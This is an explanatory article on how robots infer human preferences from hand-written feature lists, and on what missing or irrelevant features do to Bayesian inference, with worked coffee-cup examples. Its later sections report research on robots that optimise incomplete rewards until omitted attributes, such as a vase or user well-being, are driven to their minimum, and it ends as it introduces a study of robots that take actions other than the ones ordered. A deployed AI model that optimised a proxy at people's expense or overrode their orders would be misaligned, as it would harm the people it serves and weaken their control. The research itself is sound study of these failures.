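# Hand-Specified Features in Robot Preference Learning: What Missing and Irrelevant Features Do to Inference

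## How a robot learns preferences from a list of features

In robotics, preference learning means finding out how a particular person wants a task done. People can rarely write their preferences down as a formula, but they can show a robot a good motion, push its arm when it goes wrong, or pick the better of two motions. A learning algorithm can then infer a scoring rule that would account for what they did. In much of this research, a designer first lists a handful of measurable quantities, called features, that might matter to people, and the robot learns only how much each one counts. The robot can represent a person's preferences only in terms of these features, so a mistake in the list limits what it can learn.

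A common example has a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a table, past a laptop and a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate this scene with four features that matter to the task: the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stands. A trajectory is the sequence of states that the arm passes through on one way of doing the task (in their simulation, 21 waypoints). Each feature turns a state into a number, and adding up the numbers along the trajectory gives the feature's total. The reward function then scores the whole trajectory as a weighted sum of these totals:

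R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ the feature totals and θ the weights. A person who wants the cup kept low and far from the laptop has a negative weight on height and a positive weight on distance from the laptop. Some papers write a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, which only flips the signs. The designer fixes Φ and the robot estimates θ. The robot can therefore infer only reward functions that some choice of θ can produce, and these make up its hypothesis space.

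### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A demonstration is a complete trajectory, which a person typically gives by holding the robot's arm and guiding it from start to finish. It is informative because the person chose that trajectory over every other one, but it is hard to provide. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) notes that coordinating every joint of an arm is difficult and that people may not know what they want until they see it. Earlier work by the same group found that people think they want an autonomous car that drives as they do, but actually prefer a more defensive one.

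Corrections ask for less. The robot carries out its own plan and the person pushes the arm when something looks wrong. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, bend the planned trajectory in the direction of the push, treat the bent version as what the person intended, and compare the feature totals of the two:

new θ = old θ + α (Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

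where α sets the step size. Suppose a push adds 2 units of laptop distance and takes away 1 unit of height, and α is 0.1. The weight on laptop distance rises by 0.2 and the weight on height falls by 0.1, whether or not the person gave any thought to height. Losey and colleagues therefore also tried a version that changes only one weight per push, the one the person most likely meant. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, raise the same difficulty and add another: some preferences, such as those about how objects should stand in relation to each other, are impossible to express by moving the robot at all.

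In a pairwise comparison, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one, without having to guide the robot physically. When Merker and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire, people answering comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8, against 31.7 for a separate group who had guided a robot arm by hand (12 people in each group). The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant, so comparisons seem to reduce mostly physical effort. But each answer gives the robot at most one bit of information, because there are only two options.

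### The Boltzmann model and the Bayesian update

People are inconsistent, and an algorithm that took every input as the exact best the person could do would draw absurd conclusions from a shaky hand. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have chosen. The rationality parameter β controls how closely the person's choices follow reward. When β is zero, all trajectories are equally probable, and when it is very large, the person almost always chooses the best one. Here β always multiplies the reward. Some papers instead divide the reward by the parameter, which is then a temperature, and a high value means more random choice.

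A robot arm's possible trajectories form a continuum, so nobody can compute the denominator exactly. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) replaced the continuum with 1,500 sampled trajectories, produced by drawing weights at random and optimising trajectories for them. They acknowledge that this sampling has no theoretical justification, but found that it works well in practice. The make-up of the sample matters, partly because features are also used to measure which trajectories are similar.

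Comparisons avoid the difficulty. With only two trajectories, A and B, on offer, the Boltzmann model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference in reward enters, so whatever the two routes have in common drops out.

The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate θ. After each input, it multiplies each θ's probability by the likelihood of the input under that θ, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next input.

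Take two routes for the cup that are identical except that route A has 1 unit more laptop distance than route B. Let β be 1, and suppose that the robot considers just two weights for laptop distance, 2 and 0, each with probability one half. The person chooses A. If the weight is 2, route A is better by 2 units of reward, and the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. If the weight is 0, the person does not mind the laptop and the choice is a coin toss, 0.50. The posterior probability of weight 2 is therefore

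(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5) = 0.64

Even a clear answer moves the figure only modestly, because someone indifferent to the laptop would pick the farther route half the time anyway. If the person always chose perfectly, the figure would still have risen only to 0.67. With imperfect choices, a second answer of the same kind raises it to 0.76, and five in a row raise it to 0.94.

Choice probabilities depend on the product of β and the weight, so a weight of 2 with β at 1 gives the same probabilities as a weight of 1 with β at 2. The model therefore needs some way to fix the scale. Bobu and colleagues restrict θ to vectors of length one and let β vary. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) has no separate β, so larger weights describe a more deterministic driver.

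β can also vary with the type of question, so it isn't a fixed trait of the person. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* estimated it in a small pilot at 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 when people also named the feature behind their choice. With a reward gap of 1, a person would choose the better option 83% of the time at the first value and over 99% of the time at the second. The difference may be partly because the second set of questions showed trajectories that differed in very few features, which makes them easier to compare.

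### Why designers write the list by hand

The simplest reason to use a short list of features is that it leaves few unknowns. In the cup scene, the robot has four numbers to find. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a review of over 100 papers, contrasts this with learning directly from raw observations. That approach could in principle capture anything the person cares about, but it would need a very large and varied dataset, which is hard to collect when the data come from people.

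A robot with few unknowns to learn can learn them from little data. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), ten people each answered 150 comparisons about a simulated car whose driving was described by four features: staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. About 70 answers were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly, although the researchers had fixed its speed and left only the steering to optimise.

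The other advantage of hand-specified features is that people can read their weights, which they can't do with a neural network. The tabletop task in *CRED* (2026) has a true reward of −0.1 for each waypoint over fruit, −0.1 over accessories and −2.0 over electronics, plus a weight of −1.0 on the length of the trajectory. A reader can see that each waypoint over electronics is twenty times as bad as one over fruit. The weight on length is in a different unit, so comparing it with the others takes more care.

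*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 argument that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that the features can absorb whatever is nonlinear. This is true, but it moves the difficulty to the formulas for the features, which someone has to write and which limit how good the weighted sum can be.

Designers were still writing feature lists in 2025 and 2026, particularly for driving. *PlannerForge* (2026) uses Frenetix, a motion planner for autonomous cars with thirteen named cost weights, including acceleration, jerk, offset from the lane centre and distance to obstacles. Its "Safety" mode sets the obstacle and prediction weights to their maximum values. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model takes a passenger's request and returns a whole number from 0 to 10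 for every named term in the car's cost function. Both systems depend on the same kind of list, but neither infers its weights from behaviour. The work on personal mobility vehicles does. Its planner generates a finite set of candidate motions, and the researchers treat the candidate closest to what the human driver did as the driver's choice. They then fit the feature weights to those choices with the Boltzmann model.

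In a similar case, Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen, using features for distance to the stove, distance to the cat and how directly the blade points at the cat. These examples are research systems, so they do not show how common feature lists are in commercial robots. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, note that features may now be hand-crafted, learned from data or generated by a language model. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a linear reward and then revises the feature set itself. In each case, the reward is still a weighted sum and still depends on which features are in the list.

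### Missing, irrelevant and badly written features

A missing feature affects the person's choices but is absent from the robot's feature set. In one example from Bobu and colleagues (2020), the robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The person giving the demonstration wanted the cup kept away from their body, a preference that no weighting of those three features can express.

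An irrelevant feature is one that is on the robot's list but has no effect on the person's reward. The coffee scene in *Asking Smarter Questions* includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen, and the robot's list has a feature for each. The true weights of these features are zero, but the robot has to learn that from the same few answers it needs to learn the laptop feature's weight.

In their 2023 review, Bobu and colleagues treat including the features that matter and leaving out those that don't as separate requirements. Their measure of how well a robot's features match a person's has one term for how closely a linear transformation of the robot's features can reproduce the person's, and another that penalizes each dimension the robot uses. A designer who adds features to be safe is therefore less likely to omit one that matters, but more likely to include one that doesn't.

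The remaining fault occurs when the list includes a feature the person cares about, but its formula doesn't match what they mean. This is harder to spot because the feature has the right name. The work above, for example, defines "distance to the laptop" in two ways. The 2026 simulation uses horizontal distance, so with a linear reward, an extra ten centimetres changes the reward as much at two metres as it does right beside the keyboard. The 2020 formula is a penalty that shrinks to zero at a set radius and stays there. Most people probably mean something closer to the 2020 formula, but the designer chooses the radius for them.

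Even a listed feature can fail to capture context. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) observe that distance to a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off, and that a mug's distance from a laptop matters more when the mug is full. A feature that measures only distance has the same value in either case. This could also be called a missing feature, since a designer could add "laptop distance times fullness of the cup" to the list, and the line between the two problems is blurred. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues prefer to keep the person's weights fixed and adjust the feature to the context, because they argue that the underlying preference for safety has not changed.

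There is some evidence that ordinary formulas fall short in this way. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues gave a simulated car four hand-written features, including the sine of the heading angle for driving straight, and had a small neural network learn a fifth from each of 15 drivers' comparisons. Prediction of new choices improved for 14 of the 15, by between 2% and 21%. For one driver examined closely, the learned feature peaked at straight ahead and fell off much more sharply than the sine. This suggests that the hand-written formula penalized small deviations too little for this driver, but the network may have been picking up things missing from the list altogether, and better prediction does not distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters because the two problems are repaired differently. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting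 Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with features the robot had learned earlier, a feature that fails in a new setting is repaired by augmenting its existing data, while a missing feature requires new data from the person.

Even with a good list of features, a robot can learn little from poor demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues describe someone who cares about the laptop but, while concentrating on holding the cup upright, carries it past the laptop at varying distances. They model this by giving each feature its own β. When the β for laptop distance is close to zero, every value of the laptop weight makes the demonstrations almost equally likely, so the robot cannot tell whether the teacher was inattentive or does not mind where the laptop is.

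## What the robot infers when a feature is missing

When a robot's feature list lacks the feature a person cares about, the robot can become confident in a wrong weight, whereas a robot that cannot tell whether its teacher is inattentive or indifferent stays uncertain. Keeping a posterior does little to prevent this false confidence, because the probabilities must sum to one over the hypotheses the robot has. Evidence against one hypothesis therefore makes the others more probable, even if all of them are poor. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods infer which hypothesis might be correct without checking whether any of them is.

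### Five choices about the cup

The robot from the earlier example again considers weights of 2 and 0 for laptop distance, with β at 1. This time the person cares only about the cup's distance from their body, and the robot has no feature for that. In every comparison, the person picks the route that keeps the cup farther from them.

In the first three comparisons, the laptop is in front of the person, so the route they pick is also one unit farther from the laptop. The posterior probability of weight 2 rises as it did before, to 0.85 after the third answer. Then someone moves the laptop to the far side of the table. In the next two comparisons, the person still picks the route farther from themselves, but it now passes one unit closer to the laptop. This choice has probability 0.12 under weight 2 and 0.50 under weight 0, so the posterior probability of weight 2 falls to 0.57 and then to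 0.24.

Suppose the robot has to act after the third answer, on the rearranged table. Its expected weight on laptop distance is 1.7, so it would carry the coffee away from the laptop and towards the person. To gain one unit of laptop distance, it would accept a detour that loses up to 1.7 units of reward. The robot could not have detected this mistake from the first three answers, because a person protecting the laptop and a person protecting their own body would have made the same choices.

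After the fifth answer, the expected weight is still positive, at 0.47, so a robot that maximises expected reward still heads for the person if nothing else separates the two routes. Enough further conflicts would bring the weight close to 0, which is the correct value for the laptop. But the robot would then give the two options in every choice about equal probability, even though a single distance that it doesn't measure would predict all the choices.

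### Where the posterior settles

Because each Bayesian update is a multiplication, the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses is a sum with one term per answer. Over many answers, the average term approaches the difference between two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far each hypothesis is from the truth:

KL(g ‖ p_θ) = Σ g(x) log( g(x) / p_θ(x) )

Here g(x) is the true frequency of answer x and p_θ(x) is its probability under θ. The divergence is zero only when the two agree everywhere, and it is large when θ gives a low probability to a frequent answer. If one hypothesis's divergence is smaller than another's by d, the odds in its favour grow roughly as exp(n·d) after n answers. This speed depends only on the gap between the two hypotheses, so the odds can grow just as fast when both fit the answers poorly.

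*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) illustrates this with a fair coin and a model that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. If the model starts with equal prior probabilities for the two, it predicts heads with probability 0.45. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds favour 0.6, the value closer to the truth, by about 790 to 1. The model then predicts heads with probability of nearly 0.6, so the data have made it more confident but less accurate.

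In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations, *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) identifies this set as the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, in which case the posterior need not settle. Suppose the cup robot considered weights of 2 and −2, and the laptop stood on the person's side in a random half of the scenes. The two weights are then equally wrong, and each answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of 7.4 in one direction or the other. Among 100 answers, an excess of ten in one direction is ordinary. That excess makes the odds about 500 million to one, and later answers can reverse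 them.

For many feature-based robots, the simpler outcome, a single best wrong answer, is more likely. With a linear reward and pairwise comparisons, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so it has no separate local peaks. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) covers misspecified models of this kind, provided the prior is also log-concave. Bobu and colleagues used a prior restricted to weight vectors of length one, which falls outside that setting. Convergence itself can also fail. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a logistic model whose posterior never reaches the closest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) attributes this failure to the model having infinitely many dimensions, whereas the cup example has only four weights.

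The width of the posterior is no more trustworthy than its centre. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that when the model is wrong, the posterior's spread no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between samples, and more data generally doesn't reduce the effect of the error. According to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), the resulting intervals can be too narrow or too wide.

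The closest hypothesis also depends on which situations the data come from. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) includes this dependence in its definition of the divergence. For the cup robot with weights 2 and 0, the posterior converges on weight 2 if more than 72% of the person's answers favour the route farther from the laptop, and on weight 0 otherwise. Where people tend to leave their laptops can therefore change the result even when the person's preferences stay the same.

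### How much weight the known feature absorbs

A robot that can choose any weight will usually land somewhere in between, and for linear models there is an exact formula for where. Suppose the person gave a numerical score for how much better one route is than the other, and the robot fitted those scores by least squares using only the feature it has. It would find

fitted weight = true known weight + missing weight × Cov(known, missing) / Var(known)

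The ratio at the end is the slope from regressing the missing feature on the known one. It measures how much the missing feature typically changes when the known one changes by one unit. Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. Statisticians call the result Cochran's formula, which *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) traces to 1938.

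In the five cup scenes, the difference in laptop distance between the two routes equals the difference in body distance three times and is its opposite twice. If the routes are in random order, both differences average zero, their covariance is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and each has a variance of 1. The ratio of covariance to variance is therefore 0.2. To a robot that lacks the body-distance feature, a person with a weight of 2 on body distance and none on the laptop would seem to have a laptop weight of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the robot saw only the first three scenes, the ratio would be 1 and the apparent laptop weight would be 2.

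Corrections can also lead the robot to put weight on the wrong feature. In the opening example of *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes the arm away from herself and the robot learns to move closer to the table.

Choice data add a second distortion that the linear formula leaves out. Suppose a person has a weight of 2 on laptop distance and 2 on body distance, and the two vary independently across scenes. Their covariance is zero, so a linear fit would recover the laptop weight correctly, but a fit to choices underestimates it. When body distance also favours the route farther from the laptop, a Boltzmann chooser takes that route 98% of the time, and when body distance opposes it, 50% of the time. The average is 74%, which a robot that models only laptop distance reproduces with a weight of 1.05, because it treats the effect of body distance as noise in the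 person's choices.

Medical statisticians know the same effect from clinical trials. Randomising treatment keeps a linear estimate of its effect unbiased when the analyst omits other relevant variables, but *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) confirms that a logistic estimate stays biased. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) finds that, with many options to choose from, omitting a predictor makes the predicted probabilities more equal. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) points out that when the missing feature correlates with a known one, the net error has no predictable sign, because the correlation and the shrinkage can bias the estimate in opposite directions.

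Placing the laptop at random therefore removes the more dangerous error, in which the robot attributes one feature's effect to another, but leaves the shrinkage. Shrinkage alone is fairly harmless if it affects all the learned weights equally, because halving every weight doesn't change the best trajectory. It matters when the robot also uses a term with a preset weight, such as a penalty on path length, because that term then counts for too much.

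### Terrain that was absent from training

Scenes can also fail to vary a feature at all, in which case the data say nothing about its weight. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from this case. A designer writes a reward function that works well in a training environment, and the robot then meets terrain that the training environment didn't contain. They propose that the robot treat the written reward, the proxy, as evidence about the true reward w. Their key assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better it makes the robot behave in training, judged by the true reward:

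P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where φ̃ stands for the average feature totals when the robot follows the proxy in the training environment. The robot inverts this with Bayes' rule. If training had no lava in it, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour, so both remain equally plausible and the posterior on the lava weight stays as wide as the prior.

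The robot then plans cautiously by drawing sample weights from the posterior and looking for the trajectory with the best worst-case reward across them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for the whole trajectory, probably because a single sample then doesn't have to assign low reward to every terrain at once.

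The test used a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the easy version, the robot had an indicator for lava, but the designer hadn't considered what weight to give it. In the harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw numbers produced by each type of terrain, and the designer's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the designer's reward literally. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

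This can help the cup robot only if its inputs carry information about the feature the designer forgot. In Lavaland, the designer forgot about lava, but the robot's inputs still distinguished lava from dirt, either through the indicator or through the 50 numbers. A robot that measures only laptop distance has no weight on body distance to be unsure about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and that if the inputs were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear reward would come close. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the space of true rewards can differ from the space of proxies, so a designer could write a simple reward while the robot reasons about a richer one, but someone still has to supply the richer one. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good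 surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

A related method makes it easier to cover a variety of environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines these as independent evidence about one true reward. Across a gridworld and a robot arm task, people took 51.4% less time than when they wrote a single reward for all environments, and the combined reward lost 69.8% less true reward in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. However, the participants were reproducing behaviour that the researchers showed them, so they could not discover a preference that the listed features could not express.

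### How much a learner with fewer features can lose

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, do allow the learner to lack a feature outright. The true reward of a state is w* · φ(s), where w* has length one, and the learner sees only Aφ(s). A is a matrix, which in the simplest case just deletes some of the features. The kernel of A contains every change in the features that is invisible to the learner, and the teaching risk is the most that an invisible change of length one can matter:

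ρ = max { w* · v : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

When A only deletes features, the teaching risk ρ is the length of the deleted part of w*. If a person puts a weight of 0.8 on laptop distance and 0.6 on body distance, the laptop-only robot has a teaching risk of 0.6. For the person who cares only about distance from their body, the risk is 1, the maximum.

Suppose the learner copies the teacher so well that, in the features it can see, their expected totals differ by less than ε. Haug and colleagues prove that their true performance then differs by less than

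ε / σ(A) + ρ · D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A), which equals 1 when A only deletes features, corrects for any shrinking of the visible ones. Better imitation reduces the first term. No number of demonstrations reduces the second.

Their smallest example is a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, in which the learner can detect only the middle cell. The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks identical to going left and alternating between the first two, so it may go left even after a perfect demonstration. A teacher who alternates between the third and fourth cells earns less but teaches more safely, because the only other deterministic policy that looks the same alternates between the second and third, which earns more than alternating between the first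 two.

Haug and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that whenever ρ is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. A robot with a missing feature may therefore mistake a flawless demonstration for a slightly flawed one. Computing ρ requires knowing w*, so a teacher or an analyst can use it, but the robot cannot compute it.

### What optimisation does to the attributes left out

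Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a robot optimises a reward with missing features as far as it can, regardless of how it got that reward. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. The robot's reward rises with only some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep increasing every attribute forever.

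Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and get a higher reward, so the process could not have converged. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives a household example, in which a robot rewarded only for reaching a door takes the shortest path and knocks over a vase.

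Reaching the minimum can be a disaster, and the second theorem states when. Loosely, whatever level the person sets, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually leaves the person below that level. The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute is worth less and less, relative to the resources it uses up, as there is more of it.

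Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. A system that rewards only two of them and lets the others fall to zero reaches about 7.1 on each of the rewarded two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, so early measurements would suggest success, but it then levels off and falls while the proxy keeps improving.

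The cup task fits this model only partly, because the cup can't get closer to the person than touching them, which limits the loss. The first theorem applies more directly. If the robot can increase laptop distance only by reducing body distance, and it has a positive laptop weight with nothing to oppose it, it will reduce body distance to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is for the person to keep revising the reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had compared reward functions to commercial contracts, which parties often leave incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later model, the person always lists the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement near the current state if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot may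 waste resources, the best guaranteed gain is zero, which the person gets by switching it off at once.

### When an omission does little harm

In the simplest safe case, the missing feature is the same for every option, so it cancels out of each comparison and doesn't affect what the person chooses or what the robot should do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for optimisation: if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, and its reward is correct for their current values, every gain in its reward is a real gain for the person. They concede that it is hard to hold many unspecified attributes constant. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that the robot can infer some of them from the state of the room, since people have probably taken care to avoid a vase that is still standing in a busy passage. Their algorithm still needs suitable features, including one for the vase,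 and it learns little from a vase in a corner that nobody walks past.

An omission can also be harmless because a known feature stands in for the missing one. As long as the laptop stays right in front of the person, a robot with a weight of 2 on laptop distance does exactly what the person wants. Its loss is zero even though its teaching risk is 1, the worst possible, because the bound allows for behaviours that differ only in body distance, and there are none in this setup.

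A small missing weight is more dependably safe, because it keeps the teaching risk ρ small in any scene. Even a large ρ is often tolerable. Haug and colleagues trained learners with randomly chosen views of a 20-by-20 gridworld that had 100 true features. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well at fairly high risk, so the bound is overly conservative. The learners did best when future rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because they then needed to know of only one good place to go, even a distant one, rather than recognise whichever was nearest.

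## Irrelevant features in weighted-sum rewards

An irrelevant feature should do no harm in principle, because the robot can give it a weight of zero. Suppose a person cares only about distance to the laptop, but the robot's feature list also includes distance to an apple. The true reward, with a weight of 2 on laptop distance and 0 on apple distance, is still in the hypothesis space. More evidence can therefore lead the robot to the true reward, which is impossible when the feature that matters is missing. With limited data, though, the robot will usually estimate a nonzero weight for apple distance.

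### How many more answers a longer list needs

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) starts from a known result for comparison models such as Bradley-Terry. When a robot fits d weights to n answers by maximum likelihood, its error is proportional to d/n. This error is the squared mistake in the predicted reward gap between the two options, averaged over the comparisons the person answered. In the coffee scene, the four irrelevant features double the number of features to eight, so the robot needs about twice as many answers to reach the same error.

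A long feature list can fit any set of answers when there are very few of them. Suppose the person ignores the routes and answers sixteen comparisons by coin toss. By Thomas Cover's counting formula, some choice of weights agrees with all sixteen answers about 2% of the time if the robot has four features, and 50% of the time if it has eight. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends Cover's work to answers that do depend on the features. For large problems with normally distributed features, it finds a sharp threshold in the number of answers per feature, below which a perfect fit almost always exists and above which it almost never does. The threshold is two for coin-toss answers and rises as the real preferences get stronger.

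When a set of weights fits the preference data perfectly, doubling them all always raises the likelihood. Maximum likelihood therefore has no finite solution, and the robot ends up nearly certain of preferences the person may not have. Merker and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to one, which keeps the weights finite but doesn't ensure that the vector points in the right direction.

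Even several answers per feature may not be enough for the usual error bars to hold. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) reports a simulation with 4,000 observations and 800 independent features, half of which had no effect. Across repeated samples, the estimated weights of the features with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the textbook formula. In a similar simulation, the fitted weights were about 1.5 times the true ones. Having too many features for the data therefore inflates the weights in a choice model, whereas missing features shrink them. Robot preference learning can have a similar ratio of five observations per feature, even though 800 features would be extreme.

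### When an irrelevant feature moves with a relevant one

The d/n rule ignores correlation, because it measures only how well the robot predicts reward gaps in the comparisons it has seen. The weights themselves can be much worse than those predictions. In linear regression with two features, correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

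where r is the correlation between the features. With more than two features, r² becomes the share of one feature's variance that all the others together can predict. The factor is 1.3 at r = 0.5, about 10 at r = 0.95 and about 50 at r = 0.99. At 0.95, the robot therefore needs ten times as many observations to estimate the weight as precisely as it could with uncorrelated features.

This formula is exact for linear regression but only a guide for choice models. The information an answer gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen option. That product is 0.25 when both options are equally likely and 0.10 when the person picks one option 88% of the time, so the inflation depends mostly on how correlated the features are in close comparisons. Simulations by Sur and Candès also show that an estimated weight can vary much more than expected even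 when the features are independent, where the formula predicts no inflation.

The cup robot illustrates the effect of this inflation when the apple is right beside the laptop, so that every route one unit farther from the laptop is also one unit farther from the apple. The robot starts with probability one half on each of two hypotheses: a weight of 2 on distance from the laptop and 0 on distance from the apple, or the reverse. Both hypotheses predict every answer equally well, so even a thousand answers would leave the posterior equal to the prior. The robot's expected weight on each distance is therefore 1. This causes no trouble as long as the apple doesn't move, because the two weights add up to the correct total of 2.

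Then someone moves the apple across the table. The robot now compares two routes, the first of which is one unit farther from the laptop and one unit closer to the apple than the second. It is indifferent between them, although the person prefers the first by 2 units of reward. A single comparison of these routes would raise the probability of the correct hypothesis to 0.88, whereas more answers of the earlier kind would not have helped. Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but with two equally variable features and r = 0.95, the variance of linear regression's estimate of the difference between their weights is 39 times that of its estimate of their sum.

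The correlation can also come from how the person's body moves. Losey and colleagues simulated someone who wanted the cup closer to the table and did not care how close it came to them. The robot had features for both distances. When the simulated person pushed the cup down, they also tended to pull it towards themselves, and a robot that updated every weight after each push wrongly learned that they wanted the cup closer to them. They had to correct this with later pushes. On average, they corrected that robot at 5.24 timesteps, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

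### How a small weight becomes a large score

An error in a feature's weight matters in proportion to how much the feature can vary. Suppose the robot gives an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.05 instead of 0. If the feature can reach 100, the error can add as much as 5 points to the score. If laptop distance has a weight of 2, the robot would give up to 2.5 units of laptop distance to gain those 5 points. A feature summed along a trajectory can easily reach 100, since an average of about 5 over 21 waypoints is enough. Because the robot looks for the highest-scoring trajectory, it will tend to find one that exploits the error.

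The data would have been more likely to expose the mistake if the feature had varied more in them. If two otherwise equal routes had differed by 100 units on the irrelevant feature, the faulty weight would have predicted that the person picks one of them over 99% of the time, and a few answers would have shown this to be wrong. If the routes had differed by only 1 unit, the predicted probability would have been 51%, when the correct value is 50%. It would take about 1,600 such comparisons to reduce the standard error of the weight to 0.05. An irrelevant feature is therefore dangerous when it barely changes during teaching but can change a great deal afterwards.

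Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, as Losey and colleagues do, doesn't solve this by itself. The feature that could reach 100 now reaches 1, but the same data would give it a weight a hundred times as large, so the error in the score is still 5. Rescaling matters if the robot also penalises large weights, because the penalty then doesn't depend on each feature's original range.

### An experiment on obedience

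*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the most direct comparison of missing and irrelevant features. The paper studies when a robot should follow a person's orders and when it should do what it thinks the person really wants. In each round of a repeated game, the person orders one of ten actions. The robot sees the order, updates its estimate of the person's weights, and takes the action it now rates highest, which may not be the one ordered. The rounds do not affect each other, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

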